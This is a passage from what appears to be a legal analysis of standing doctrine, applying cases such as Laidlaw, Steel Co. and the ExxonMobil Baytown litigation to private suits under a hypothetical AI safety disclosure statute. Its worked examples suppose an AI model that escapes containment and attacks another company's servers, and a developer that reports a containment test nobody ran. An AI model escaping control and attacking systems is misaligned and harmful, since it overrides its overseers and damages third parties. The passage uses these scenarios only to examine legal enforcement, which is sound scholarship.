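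The plaintiff must also trace the risk to the violation she sues over, which is harder when the developer only failed to disclose something. Skipping a containment test makes an escape more likely, but failing to publish a report on a test the model passed probably doesn't. The plaintiff could argue that developers who must report publicly take more care, but she would need evidence that this developer would have behaved differently.

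### An organisation's time and money

Watchdog groups are the most likely plaintiffs because they read the frameworks and notice when a developer ignores them. Until recently, many of them could easily argue that they had standing. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a property company lied to black testers about which apartments were available. The testers worked with an organisation that helped people find housing, and the Supreme Court held that the organisation could sue because the lies had impaired its counselling and forced it to spend resources tracing the discrimination. Lower courts often read this to mean that an organisation has standing whenever it diverts staff and money to fight a violation.

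The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. Four anti-abortion medical associations and several doctors challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions in 2016 and 2021 to relax its rules on mifepristone, an abortion drug. The associations said the changes had forced them to conduct their own studies, draft petitions to the agency and educate the public, which took resources away from their other work. All nine justices ruled against them. Justice Kavanaugh wrote that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by paying to gather information and campaign against the defendant's actions. Otherwise, he reasoned, any group could challenge almost any policy by spending a dollar opposing it. He described *Havens* as an unusual case in which false information had interfered directly with a service the organisation provided, much as a manufacturer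 injures a shop by selling it defective goods.

The associations also suggested that if they could not challenge the agency, nobody could. The Supreme Court called this the "if not us, who?" argument and rejected it, as it had before, reasoning that some matters belong to the political process. That reasoning weakens the argument that private suits are needed because officials will not act.

Watchdog groups may still have standing after the decision. The justices noted that the associations had not claimed an informational injury or pointed to any federal law requiring the agency to give them the information on request. A group suing under an AI disclosure law could claim that injury and point to the law's disclosure requirement. A group that cannot rely on its own expenses may also sue on behalf of a member who has standing, as environmental groups usually do.

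### How privacy plaintiffs have fared

No court has yet ruled on standing under an AI safety statute, so privacy cases are the best available evidence of how lower courts treat new statutory harms. *How Close Is Close Enough* (Hua 2026) covers 579 federal privacy decisions on Westlaw from 2018 to 2024 that involved a statutory claim and ruled on whether the injury was concrete, excluding those that higher courts had overturned. Courts found a concrete injury in 63.4 percent of the 224 decisions before *TransUnion* and 56.9 percent of the 355 after it. The rate fell to 47 percent in 2022 and had recovered to 63 percent by 2024, perhaps because plaintiffs learned to write better complaints.

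That drop is much smaller than the more alarmed commentators expected, and it comes entirely from cases under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, which restricts how companies pursue debtors. The success rate in those cases fell from 23 of 32 before *TransUnion* to 24 of 98 after it. In the rest of Hua's cases, the rate rose from 62 percent to 69 percent.

Many plaintiffs in the debt cases complained that a collector had passed their details to an outside company, such as a mailing firm, and compared this to the old wrong of publicising someone's private life. After *TransUnion*, that comparison succeeded in 1 of 42 cases. It usually failed because nobody could show that a third party had read anything. Plaintiffs who compared an unwanted letter or call to an intrusion on their privacy succeeded in 14 of 28 cases. Courts found a concrete injury in 11 of 12 later cases under California's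 consumer privacy act, which lets people sue only if their data has been stolen or exposed. Hua concludes that legislators should tie new rights to harms that courts already recognise.

Her figures need careful reading because she counted a case as a success if any plaintiff or claim passed, and the mix of statutes changed between the two periods. The rate also varied by circuit, rising from 58 to 72 percent in the Ninth, which includes California, and falling from 56 to 40 percent in the Seventh, which includes Illinois. Above all, privacy statutes mostly protect a person's own data, whereas AI safety laws protect the public from dangers that have usually not materialised. Plaintiffs under AI safety laws would therefore more often resemble the debtors whose letters nobody read than the customers whose data was stolen.

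Beske thinks the whole approach is a mistake because it stops Congress from letting people sue for damages before harm occurs. Her main example is the Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003, which banned shops from printing more than the last five digits of a card number on a receipt. Customers could claim up to $1,000 if a shop did so wilfully. Congress wanted to prevent identity theft, and regulators have little chance of finding offending receipts on their own. Yet since *TransUnion*, nearly every court has held that a customer who receives such a receipt has suffered no injury. Beske imagines a similar law for steelworkers exposed to benzene, which can cause leukaemia decades later. After *TransUnion*, Congress could not let them claim damages at the time of exposure. She thinks Justice Kavanaugh's example of the reckless driver is misleading because the woman in it knows she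 got home safely, whereas the steelworker will not know for years whether the benzene harmed him.

Business groups see the same rulings as a necessary correction. The Institute for Legal Reform (2022), an arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, complains of a "barrage of no-injury class actions" in which whole classes could claim damages by proving only a violation. Both sides may overstate the effect of *TransUnion*, at least on receipt cases. In Hua's sample, courts had already turned away 13 of 14 receipt cases before that decision, which suggests that most of the change came from *Spokeo*.

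Beske's criticism is persuasive where only the victim is likely to notice the breach. It has less force when a safety framework is missing from a developer's website, because an official can notice that as easily as anyone. Congress can still regulate risk through agencies, which can fine a company without waiting for an accident. But it can no longer give that job to people whom the risk has not yet hurt, and they are most of the people who would want to do it for AI.

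### Six plaintiffs under the example statute

Suppose the developer has committed three violations. It skipped a containment test its framework required, released a model without the safety report the framework promised, and, after the model escaped and attacked another company's servers, reported the incident to the Commerce Department ten days late.

| Plaintiff | Best injury to claim | Likely result |
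|---|---|---|
| A user of the model | Chose the model without the promised report | Fails, unless the user relied on such reports |
| A safety researcher who needs the report | Missing information | Probably passes |
| The company whose servers the model attacked | Damage, lost business and repair costs | Passes over the skipped test; probably fails over the late report |
| A neighbour of the laboratory | Danger from living nearby | Usually fails |
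| An advocacy group | Staff time spent investigating | Fails, unless it has an injured member or service |
| A member of the public | The breach itself, or a share of the catastrophic risk | Fails |

Most users have never opened a safety report. Like the people who received the credit bureau's letters in TransUnion v. Ramirez, they could not show that a missing one made any difference to them. A hospital that reads each report before letting its doctors use a new model has a stronger claim to injury. If a missing report forced it to pay for its own tests or delay a rollout, it lost the benefit the report was meant to provide. The developer would reply that the hospital cannot create standing by choosing to spend money. But the hospital is a customer trying to use a product safely, and in FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine the Supreme Court listed customers among those whom lax regulation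 of a business may injure.

The researcher has the strongest claim to missing information. Suppose she compares developers' safety tests, has asked this developer for its report, and cannot finish a funded study without it. Her purpose is close to the statute's, and even the Second and Tenth Circuits might accept the delay to her work as a sufficient consequence. The weak point is her right to the report, because the statute entitles the public to the framework, and the developer promised the report only in that framework. If the developer had not published the framework, her claim would be very like the one in *Akins*. She could not sue over the late incident report, because she was never entitled to see it.

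The attacked company clearly has a concrete injury, since it must pay for repairs. But the injury must be traceable to the violation. The model broke into the servers before the incident report was due, so the ten-day delay cannot have caused the break-in. The company could sue over the delay only if the delay made the harm worse, for instance because the model went on using stolen passwords that the company would have changed after an earlier warning. The skipped containment test is a much better basis for the suit if the test would probably have caught the problem. If thieves had stolen the model and launched the attack, the company would also have to show that their conduct was predictable. The earlier attack would also make it easier for the company to show a substantial risk of another one, much as the anti-abortion group did in Ohio.

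People who live near a polluting factory often make good plaintiffs. In *Laidlaw*, the Supreme Court found that neighbours had standing because they had stopped using a river after reasonably fearing what was in it. Living near an AI laboratory, however, adds nothing to a person's risk from a model that escapes over the internet, because the model is as dangerous to someone a thousand miles away. Living nearby would matter, as it does with a factory, if the skipped test concerned something physical on the site, such as a model that operates equipment in a biology laboratory. The neighbour would still have to prove that the danger was substantial.

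An advocacy group that spent months comparing the developer's conduct with its framework, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's, would lose if it relied only on the time it spent. Under *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, it has two better options. It could find a member in the researcher's position and sue on her behalf, or it could run a service that depends on accurate reports, such as safety ratings that schools use to choose software. A false report that made those ratings inaccurate would be close to the false housing information in *Havens*. A missing report would be a weaker case, since the group could tell schools that the developer had published nothing.

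A member of the public who only read about the breach in a newspaper has suffered no injury of her own, and for the reasons already given she could not show that the catastrophic risk is imminent. Before suing, she could ask the developer for the missing document and explain why she needs it, perhaps to judge a candidate's position on AI, much as the voters in *Akins* wanted campaign-finance information to evaluate candidates. In the Fourth Circuit that might be enough for standing, at least if the missing document is a framework. But her standing would then rest on the developer's refusal to give her the document, and the statute's "any person" language would have helped her very little.

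## Deterrence as redress: Steel Co. and Laidlaw

A researcher who needs a missing safety report or a company whose servers a model attacked may be able to show an injury. But under the example statute they could seek only a civil penalty paid to the Treasury, so they would have to explain how that payment helps them. The Supreme Court rejected such an explanation in *Steel Co.* (1998) and accepted one in *Laidlaw* (2000), and lower courts have to apply both decisions.

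### Seven years of missing forms

*Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998) concerned a small Chicago manufacturer that had not complied with the federal Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act. The Act requires companies that use certain dangerous chemicals to file two forms each year, one listing the chemicals they keep on site and one reporting what they release and how they dispose of their waste. The manufacturer had filed neither since the requirement began in 1988. In 1995 an environmental group sent a letter threatening to sue, and the company then filed all the overdue forms. The Environmental Protection Agency decided not to act, and the group sued once the 60-day waiting period ended.

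That law has almost the same enforcement terms as the example statute, including the payment of penalties to the Treasury. The group asked for $25,000 a day for each violation, or about $9 million a year for a single missing form.

The U.S. Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed. It assumed that going without the information had injured the group, a question it had not yet decided and would take up three months later in *Akins*. But six justices found that none of the relief the group sought would remedy that injury. A declaration that the company had broken the law would be useless because nobody disputed that it had. Justice Scalia wrote that the penalties might have counted as redress if the company had owed them to the group, but paying them to the Treasury served only the general public interest in seeing the law obeyed. He dismissed any pleasure the group might take in watching the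 company pay as "psychic satisfaction". The law review article *Psychic Satisfaction* (1998) took its title from that phrase.

The group also sought its costs, but the justices held that a plaintiff cannot gain standing by suing to recover the cost of the lawsuit itself. The group answered that it had spent some of the money before the lawsuit, finding information that the company should have filed. Scalia accepted that repayment of such research costs would have given it standing, but the act covered only litigation costs. A differently worded act might therefore have allowed the case to proceed.

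That left the group's request for permission to inspect the plant and for copies of the company's future reports. Those orders were meant to prevent new violations, and the group had not claimed that any were likely. The Justice Department urged the Court to presume that a company that stops breaking the law under threat of a lawsuit will start again. Scalia refused, because courts use that presumption against defendants who reform after the suit begins, and he would not let a plaintiff use it in place of evidence that a threat existed at the outset. The other three justices agreed that the group should lose, but only because they thought the act did not allow citizen suits over wholly past violations.

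After *Steel Co.*, a company can ignore a disclosure duty for years and escape private penalties by complying within 60 days of a citizen's notice of intent to sue. The EPA could still have sued over the missing forms, because the government does not have to show that a penalty will prevent future violations. An AI developer that published its overdue safety report during the notice period would have the same defence against a citizen suit, but the Attorney General could still sue.

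### Mercury in the North Tyger River

Laidlaw Environmental Services bought a hazardous-waste incinerator in Roebuck, South Carolina, in 1986. Its permit let it release treated water containing a daily average of no more than 1.3 parts per billion of mercury into the North Tyger River. The company tried several technical fixes but exceeded the mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995.

In April 1992 Friends of the Earth and a local group gave notice that they would sue. Laidlaw's lawyer then asked the state's environmental agency to sue the company first, since a diligently pursued state case would block the groups' suit. The agency agreed, and the lawyer drafted its complaint and paid the filing fee. On the last day of the notice period, the agency and Laidlaw settled for $100,000 and a promise to make "every effort" to comply. The trial judge held that this was not diligent prosecution,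 mainly because the state had not calculated how much Laidlaw had saved by breaking the law, and allowed the groups' suit to go ahead.

In January 1997 the judge put those savings at $1,092,581 and imposed a penalty of $405,800. Even after adding the $100,000 it had paid the state, Laidlaw was almost $587,000 ahead before legal bills. The judge thought the penalty would be enough to deter the company because it would also have to pay both its own lawyers and the groups'. The judge issued no injunction because Laidlaw had substantially complied with its permit since August 1992, two months after the groups sued. But it exceeded the mercury limit 13 more times after the suit began, most recently in January 1995.

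The groups appealed the penalty as too small but did not challenge the refusal of an injunction. With only the penalty left in dispute, the appeals court applied *Steel Co.* and ordered the case dismissed. Laidlaw later closed the plant. In January 2000 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the appeals court by seven votes to two.

### The argument, step by step

Justice Ginsburg's opinion for the majority comes down to this:

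1. When the plaintiff sues, the defendant is breaking the law or is likely to break it again.
2. That conduct injures the plaintiff or threatens to.
3. A penalty makes further violations by this defendant less likely.
4. A court order that is likely to stop or prevent an injury redresses it.
5. So the penalty redresses the plaintiff's injury, although the Treasury gets the money.

Laidlaw did not dispute that it was still breaking its permit when the groups sued, but it did dispute the injury, since the trial judge had found no proof that the mercury had harmed the river. The majority answered that standing requires harm to the plaintiff, not to the environment, and that people living nearby had reasonably given up fishing and swimming there. The evidence for this was thin. One member of the groups, Kenneth Curtis, said in a sworn statement that pollution kept him away, but under questioning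 admitted that he had not been to the river since he was "a kid" and that pollution was not why he had stopped going. The trial judge had found standing only "by the very slimmest of margins".

The idea that preventing an injury counts as redressing it is much less controversial. An injunction doesn't pay the plaintiff either, and courts grant it because it stops the harm. Scalia had written in *Steel Co.* that deterring future violations can be a remedy when the plaintiff complains of a threatened injury. He was discussing injunctions, so the dispute in *Laidlaw* was over whether a public penalty is enough like an injunction.

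### Past and continuing violations

The main difference between *Steel Co.* and *Laidlaw* is whether the company was still violating the law when it was sued. The Supreme Court had already treated that as decisive in *Gwaltney of Smithfield v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), a case about the wording of the Clean Water Act. Between 1981 and 1984, a Virginia meat-packing plant exceeded its limit on one form of nitrogen 87 times, on chlorine 34 times and on faecal bacteria 31 times. It installed new equipment, and its last reported violation was in May 1984, the month before two environmental groups sued.

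Citizens may sue a polluter "alleged to be in violation" of its permit, and the Supreme Court read the present tense to exclude wholly past violations. It reasoned that the notice period would be pointless if citizens could still sue a company that had used the time to comply. But at the start of a suit, plaintiffs needed only to allege in good faith, not prove, that the plant was violating its permit continuously or intermittently and was reasonably likely to do so again. According to the *Environmental Law Reporter*'s summary of *Chesapeake Bay Foundation v. Gwaltney* (1988), the appeals court then found that the plaintiff groups had made this allegation in good faith.

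*Gwaltney* interpreted a statute, so Congress could change the result, and it partly did for air pollution by letting citizens sue companies for repeated past violations of the Clean Air Act. *Steel Co.* rests on the Constitution, which Congress cannot amend by statute, so those plaintiffs must still show that the penalty would help prevent harm to them.

| | *Gwaltney* (1987) | *Steel Co.* (1998) | *Laidlaw* (2000) |
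|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | Nitrogen, chlorine and bacteria above permit limits | Chemical reports missing for seven years | Mercury above permit limits |
| Situation when the plaintiffs sued | Last reported violation a month earlier | All reports filed | Violations continuing |
| Source of the rule | Wording of the Clean Water Act | Article III | Article III |
| Result | Suit allowed if plaintiffs allege in good faith that violations continue | No standing to seek penalties | Standing to seek penalties |

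The group in *Steel Co.* could not use the deterrence argument because it had not claimed that the company would break the law again. Scalia also saw no basis in the facts for such a claim, although the company had ignored the law for seven years and might have seemed quite likely to do so again.

Once a plaintiff with standing has sued, the burden shifts to the defendant. Laidlaw could end the case by reforming only if it showed that it was "absolutely clear" the violations could not reasonably be expected to recur. Closing the plant might have been enough, but Laidlaw had kept its permit, so the Supreme Court sent that question back to the lower courts. A company therefore has much to gain by complying before it is sued. If Laidlaw had cleaned up in May 1992 instead of August, it might have won on the same ground as the manufacturer in Steel Co.

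Justice Stevens would have gone further than the rest of the majority. He compared civil penalties to punitive damages, which a defendant owes for what it has already done, and concluded that complying after the suit begins cannot cancel them. Scalia replied that this did not fit the majority's theory. If a citizen may seek a penalty only because it will protect her in future, she has no claim to it once the danger has passed. Scalia was right about that, which makes private claims for penalties easier to defeat than the government's.

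Lawyers still disagree about whether the two decisions are consistent. Healy, writing soon after *Laidlaw*, noted that the Court had not applied Scalia's narrow view of redressability from *Steel Co.* Scalia did not mention timing in the *Steel Co.* passage on penalties, and wrote only that money for the Treasury vindicates the public interest and does not compensate the plaintiff. But four of the six justices who had joined that part of *Steel Co.* (Rehnquist, O'Connor, Kennedy and Breyer) also joined *Laidlaw*, so they evidently saw a difference between the cases, even if Scalia did not. O'Connor, joined by Kennedy, had written separately in *Steel Co.* that an injunction might well have redressed a continuing violation.

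### Justice Scalia's objections

Scalia's dissent in *Laidlaw*, which Justice Thomas joined, criticised the neighbours' evidence of injury and then the penalty. One of his objections to the penalty was that deterrence is a public benefit. He argued that courts traditionally give relief tailored to the plaintiff's own injury, whereas a penalty that discourages all unlawful pollution benefits everyone. He thought it would be preposterous for an accident victim who fears being hurt again to ask the court to make the defendant pay damages to its other victims too, on the theory that this would make it more careful. He also relied on *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973), in which the Supreme Court held that a mother could not challenge Texas's refusal to prosecute her child's father for failing to pay support, and said that a private citizen has no legal interest in whether the state prosecutes somebody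 else.

Ginsburg replied that *Linda R.S.* concerned criminal prosecution, which has a special status, and that jailing the father would hardly have helped him pay. She did not address the accident victim. That example is weaker than it looks, because an injunction against dumping mercury also protects everyone downstream, and a court cannot clean only the water in which one plaintiff swims. A public benefit cannot by itself disqualify a remedy. Scalia's point about scale was better. An injunction should go no further than the threatened harm requires, whereas a penalty grows with the number of past violations, including those that no longer threaten anybody.

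Justice Scalia also thought the deterrent effect was speculative. He wrote that a company is deterred by fear of future penalties, not by the penalty it is already paying. That fear is almost nonexistent where violators always go free and substantial where the government regularly enforces the law. It is greater still after a public accusation and a lawsuit, and close to the maximum once the company has paid a state penalty, as Laidlaw had. The neighbours were relying on whatever fear a second penalty would add, and he thought no one could know whether that would spare them an injury.

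The majority answered that a threat deters only if the company believes someone will carry it out. Congress could reasonably conclude that a company "once hit in its pocketbook" will think twice, and the justices owed that judgment some respect. The trial judge had found the earlier state penalty far too low to remove what Laidlaw had gained, and Laidlaw had arranged the state's lawsuit itself.

A hypothetical example shows how each side could be right. Suppose that breaking the law saves a company $200,000 a year, and the company estimates a 10 percent yearly chance of a $1 million penalty. The expected cost is $100,000, so it keeps breaking the law. A citizen then wins a $1 million penalty, and the company raises its estimate to 30 percent. The expected cost is now $300,000, so it complies. But if a state lawsuit had already raised the estimate to 30 percent, the company would have complied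 anyway, and the citizen's penalty would have prevented nothing. On Scalia's own reasoning, a private penalty therefore deters most where officials have never enforced the law, which is the situation that worries advocates of private suits against AI developers.

The size of Laidlaw's penalty is more awkward for the majority. It was 37 percent of what the company had saved, and the judge found it adequate only when combined with the legal bills. Yet *Steel Co.* held that a plaintiff cannot base standing on the costs of suing. Most of the deterrence may have come from the lawyers' fees rather than the penalty, and the majority did not try to separate the two. Laidlaw could still expect a heavier penalty next time, because judges must consider a polluter's record.

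Finally, Scalia asked what penalty would fail this test if the one in Laidlaw passed, and he predicted that Congress could now hand "the entire body of public civil penalties" to private enforcers. The majority conceded that a penalty's deterrent effect might sometimes be too slight or remote to support standing, but declined to say when. Scalia's prediction was too sweeping, because a plaintiff still needs an injury of her own and a violation that is continuing or likely to recur. But the majority gave no example of a penalty that would fail the test when those requirements are met.

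Scalia also worried that when the possible penalty is much larger than the plaintiff's injury, an advocacy group can use it to extract a settlement in which the defendant pays for environmental projects the group chooses. The majority thought these dangers were exaggerated, since the government can sue first or intervene. The U.S. Department of Justice had backed the plaintiffs in all three courts, even though, as it told the justices in its brief, citizens can sue federal facilities under the same act. Scalia replied that one administration's approval deserved no weight. The Justice Department's position in the xAI case shows why he was cautious about relying on such approval. Neither he nor the majority decided the Article II question that Justice Kennedy set aside.

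### Would a token payment help?

A later case, *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), concerned a plaintiff with no future harm to prevent. Officials at a public college in Georgia had stopped a student, Chike Uzuegbunam, from speaking about his religion on campus. The college then dropped the policy they had enforced against him, but he had also asked for nominal damages, a token sum such as one dollar. The Supreme Court held eight to one, in an opinion by Justice Thomas, that such a payment redresses a completed violation of the plaintiff's own rights.

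Opponents of private penalty suits can point out that Uzuegbunam's dollar would have gone to Uzuegbunam himself. In *Steel Co.*, Scalia found that the penalties would go to the Treasury instead, and nothing in *Uzuegbunam* makes the two kinds of payment equivalent. Supporters get some help from the Court's view that a partial remedy is enough. Under that view, a developer could not defeat the deterrence argument merely by showing that a penalty would reduce the risk of another violation without eliminating it.

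On the whole, the case helps the opponents a little more. It suggests that a statute could keep a suit over a past breach alive by giving each injured person a small sum, but the decision did not excuse plaintiffs from proving a concrete injury. And because a plaintiff needs standing for each remedy separately, a valid claim to one dollar would not entitle her to seek $10 million for the Treasury.

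### ExxonMobil asks the Court to overrule Laidlaw

In December 2024 the Fifth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, left in place a $14.25 million penalty that two environmental groups had won over air pollution from ExxonMobil's complex at Baytown, Texas. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, ExxonMobil asked the Supreme Court to hear the case and overrule *Laidlaw*. Most of its argument against *Laidlaw* comes from Scalia's dissent in that case. ExxonMobil calls *Laidlaw* an "about-face" from *Steel Co.* and argues that letting private plaintiffs seek public penalties takes power from the president. It argues that this also takes power from the states, since Texas regulators had already investigated the more serious incidents at Baytown and decided what was sufficient to resolve them.

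The Supreme Court does not overrule a precedent merely for being wrong, so ExxonMobil also had to give other reasons for overruling *Laidlaw*. It called the decision's reasoning thin because the majority had asserted that penalties can deter without saying how likely deterrence must be. As a result, it said, lower courts treat every civil penalty as sufficient. It also argued that later opinions had undermined *Laidlaw*, citing *TransUnion* and concurring opinions by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett in *United States v. Texas* (2023), which stressed redressability. Finally, it argued that no one had relied on the decision, because people do not plan their affairs around penalties they will never receive and Congress has enacted no similar citizen-suit clause since 2000.

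The complaint about unclear limits has some force, because the majority did leave them unclear. ExxonMobil's main illustration is weaker. It said there was nothing left to deter because the Baytown judge had found violations unlikely to recur and impossible to avoid altogether. But the finding about recurrence came from the judge's first decision, in 2014, which the appeals court had set aside. The claim that nobody relies on *Laidlaw* is also doubtful. Congress has left private penalties in the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act in the quarter-century since the decision, presumably expecting courts to hear the suits. Without *Laidlaw*, citizens could still seek injunctions under both acts, but if a company stopped polluting as soon as it lost, their suit would bring the Treasury nothing.

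The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting ExxonMobil. E&E News' *Greens to high court* reported that the environmental groups asked the justices to keep the precedent. On 30 June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The Harris County Attorney's Office (2025) in Texas called the penalty the largest ever imposed in a Clean Air Act citizen suit. In *Supreme Court's Cert Denials Pave Way for Surge in Environmental Citizen Suits*, Blumenthal noted that the justices turned away a second citizen-suit case, from the Port of Tacoma, on the same day as ExxonMobil's, and expected more such suits.

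That may read too much into the refusal, which is not a ruling on the law and means only that fewer than four of the nine justices voted to take the case. Some may have thought *Laidlaw* correct. Others may have thought this case unsuitable for review, because the appeals court had split, in effect, nine to eight without agreeing on its reasons. By then, none of the seven justices in the *Laidlaw* majority was still on the Court, though Justice Thomas, who had dissented, was. Lower courts must keep applying *Laidlaw* unless the Supreme Court overrules it.

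## Which violations and which penalties the deterrence argument covers

Under *Laidlaw*, an injured person may seek a public penalty because it may deter the defendant from violating the law again. But judges usually base the amount on past violations, some of which may never have affected the plaintiff. The longest dispute over this mismatch is the Fifth Circuit's *Environment Texas Citizen Lobby v. ExxonMobil Corporation* (2024), the Baytown case in which ExxonMobil later asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Laidlaw*.

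### Sixteen thousand days of violation

ExxonMobil's complex at Baytown, Texas, consists of a refinery and two chemical plants on 3,400 acres. Its permits allowed the refinery alone to release about 92 pounds of benzene, which causes cancer, every hour. In December 2010 two groups, Environment Texas and the Sierra Club, sued over releases that the permits did not allow. The company's own records for October 2005 to September 2013 listed nearly ten million pounds of these unauthorized releases. Some lasted for days, while others came from incidents as minor as a fire in a cigarette-butt can that went out within a minute.

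The trial judge awarded nothing in 2014, but the appeals court held that he had counted too few violations. In 2017 he counted 16,386 "days of violation", far more than the number of days in eight years, because an incident that released a dozen pollutants in one afternoon counted as a dozen days. He estimated that Exxon had saved $14.25 million by delaying four pollution-control projects, added 50 percent, subtracted about $1.4 million it had already paid in Texas penalties, and arrived at $19.95 million.

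In 2020 three appeals judges sent the case back to the trial judge. They accepted that people living nearby had suffered injuries and that a penalty could help to prevent more. But they held that the groups needed standing for each violation, and that no one had determined which violations caused the injuries. Because separate trials on 16,386 violations would be impractical, they let the judge presume a link for some releases. The release had to have broken an emission limit above zero or been large enough that Texas required a report. It also had to have been capable of causing the kind of smell, smoke or breathing trouble that the witnesses described. For smaller releases, the groups had to prove the link. Applying this test, the judge counted 3,651 days of violations and cut the penalty to $14.25 million.

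The same three judges upheld the new figure in 2022, by two votes to one. The full court then set their decision aside and reheard the case with 17 judges. On 11 December 2024, nine of them voted to affirm the $14.25 million penalty. In a short unsigned opinion, they wrote that "Justice delayed is justice denied" and gave almost no reason except that the court had heard argument more than 18 months earlier.

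Jaffe (2024) points out in *The Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Really Doesn’t Want to Decide Who ...* that only one of the 17 judges, Chief Judge Elrod, thought the 2021 judgment was right. Seven others, led by Judge Davis, would have restored the $19.95 million. Judge Ho would have given Exxon another chance to rebut the evidence linking its releases to the injuries, but he saw no majority for any view and voted to end the rehearing. The eight dissenters, led by Judge Jones, would have allowed penalties for only about 40 days.

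The decision therefore binds nobody except the parties. Judge Jones complained that it left no guidance at all, because it also wiped out the three earlier appeals rulings in the case. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, which defends companies against citizen suits, advises clients in *Preparing for Environmental Citizen Suits in the Gulf Coast Region* that the outcome of a future case may depend on which three judges hear it. The opinions of Judge Davis and Judge Jones are still the fullest statements of the two positions a court would have to choose between in an AI case.

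### Judge Davis: the penalty concerns the future

Judge Davis reasoned that because the penalties go to the Treasury, the groups' members benefit only from cleaner air in future. The injury that matters is therefore one that is continuing or threatened when the suit begins. The members had to show that violations were still happening in December 2010, that those violations were hurting them or probably would, and that a penalty might reduce the violations. The last requirement was easy to meet because Exxon went on breaking its permits for nearly three years after the suit began. On this view, past violations are evidence that more will follow. They also help the judge set the amount of the penalty, but only after standing is settled.

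He required the groups to show standing for each limit they wanted to enforce, though not for each day on which Exxon had broken it, because the Clean Air Act lets citizens enforce an "emission standard or limitation". A general complaint about pollution was therefore not enough. He then matched pollutants to complaints. For instance, hydrogen sulfide smells of rotten eggs, and members had noticed that smell.

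He linked the pollution to the members using a test from *Sierra Club v. Cedar Point Oil* (1996), which is met if the defendant exceeded its permit, the plaintiffs use the affected area, and the pollutant causes the kind of harm they describe. He saw no need for a special rule about trivial incidents such as the burning cigarette butts, because a judge can impose a trivial penalty for them.

### Judge Jones: each violation must have hurt somebody

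Judge Jones accepted that penalties can redress an injury by deterring, but objected that the groups had not connected most of the violations to their members. She reasoned that courts exist to remedy harms to plaintiffs, and that a person hurt by one unlawful act has no standing to sue over another that did not affect them. She borrowed an example from the 2020 ruling, in which somebody who moves from Florida to Baytown in 2005 plainly cannot sue over a release in 2004. Yet the groups openly argued that the penalty should be no smaller even if their member had arrived a month before the suit.

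The permits also made it harder to link what members noticed to violations. One member testified that she could "sometimes" smell the plant when she drove into town, but the permits allowed the refinery to release more than 3,200 pounds of sulfur dioxide an hour, so nobody could tell whether she had smelled a violation. Two other members, Richard Shae Cottar and Sharon Sprayberry, had complained about particular flares at the time, and five of those incidents could be matched to Exxon's reports to the state. Those five account for the 40 days.

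She also found that the 2020 shortcuts gave strange results. A release of 1.23 pounds of carbonyl sulfide counted because it broke a limit above zero, but a release of 13.5 pounds did not, because the limit was zero and the groups had not shown that the gas got past the fence.

Under her rule, the groups could have asked members which days they spent in Baytown and used computer models of the wind to show which unlawful releases had reached them. She did not require a witness to have smelled a given release at a given minute.

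Judge Davis had the stronger logical argument. Exxon conceded that a penalty redresses an injury by preventing future violations, but wanted plaintiffs to trace their past injuries to past violations. Judge Davis quoted the Justice Department's reply that an injury "cannot both have occurred in the past and be preventable in the future". *Laidlaw* also supports him, since the Supreme Court never separated the violations that had hurt the neighbours from the rest of the company's 489 mercury violations. Jaffe also thought Judge Davis's side probably had the better argument.

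Judge Jones was right, though, that a newcomer with a modest worry about the future could demand a penalty based on everything the company had done within the five-year time limit. A Supreme Court that disliked *Laidlaw* could adopt her rule and shrink most citizen suits without overruling anything.

### Four violations under the example statute

The example statute sets a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation and each further day it continues. Suppose the best-placed plaintiff sues over each of four breaches.

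| Violation | What Judge Davis's approach would allow | What Judge Jones's approach would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework never published | A penalty for all 151 days | A penalty for 92 days |
| Incident report ten days late | Nothing, unless more late reports are likely | Nothing, unless more late reports are likely |
| False statement, corrected before suit | Nothing, unless another is likely | Nothing, unless another is likely |
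| Containment test skipped for three models | A penalty for all three | A penalty for the one that led to harm |

A developer does not publish its framework on 1 January, when it is due. A researcher begins a funded study of such documents on 1 March and asks for this one, but does not receive it. She gives notice on 1 April and sues on 1 June, when the framework is still unpublished and the breach has lasted 151 days. Under Judge Davis's approach, she can claim up to $151 million for the whole period, because the breach is continuing and the penalty may end it. Under Judge Jones's approach, the suit can also go ahead, but she can claim only for the 92 days since she first needed the document, up to $92 million.

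The incident report was due on 4 March and arrived on 14 March. If the attacked company can prove that the delay made matters worse, it would satisfy Judge Jones on traceability. But no penalty can shorten a delay that has already ended. The notice period is 60 days, so even if the company had given notice on the day the report was due, it could not have sued before 3 May. A breach this short will always end before a citizen can sue, so she has to show a pattern that is likely to continue, and also that the next late report will probably hurt her. An attacked company would struggle to prove the second point, and outsiders would seldom know of a pattern because incident reports are confidential.

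The example statute has no separate ban on false statements, so suppose that the framework promised accurate reports. The developer reports that a new model passed a containment test that nobody ran. A hospital relies on the report, learns the truth, and spends $200,000 on its own tests. The developer corrects the report before the hospital can sue. The hospital can trace its loss to the false report, but it needs damages, and the statute provides only a penalty paid to the Treasury. If the correction instead comes a week after the hospital sues, the case survives unless the developer meets the same heavy burden that Laidlaw faced. If the framework also required the containment test, that breach continues after the correction.

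**A repeated failure to follow the framework.** In its framework, the developer commits to a containment test before every release. It skipped the test for three of its last five models, and it plans a new release in the autumn. One of those three models escaped and attacked another company. This is the strongest of the four cases because the record makes a further breach likely and the attacked company has reason to fear it. Under Judge Davis's approach, all three skipped tests count because they are repeated breaches of the same commitment. Under Judge Jones's approach, the company could seek a penalty only for the skipped test that led to the attack.

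Judge Davis's approach would be harder to apply to AI. An air permit lists its limits pollutant by pollutant, so it is easy to see what counts as one standard. An AI developer writes its own framework, and a promise to "evaluate and mitigate catastrophic risks" could be one commitment or twenty. If it is one, somebody hurt by a skipped test could also seek penalties for a missing safety report that she had no interest in reading. A court would probably resist that. In *Inland Empire Waterkeeper v. Corona Clay* (2021), a water-pollution case that Judge Davis cited, the Ninth Circuit examined standing separately for unlawful discharges and for failures to monitor and report.

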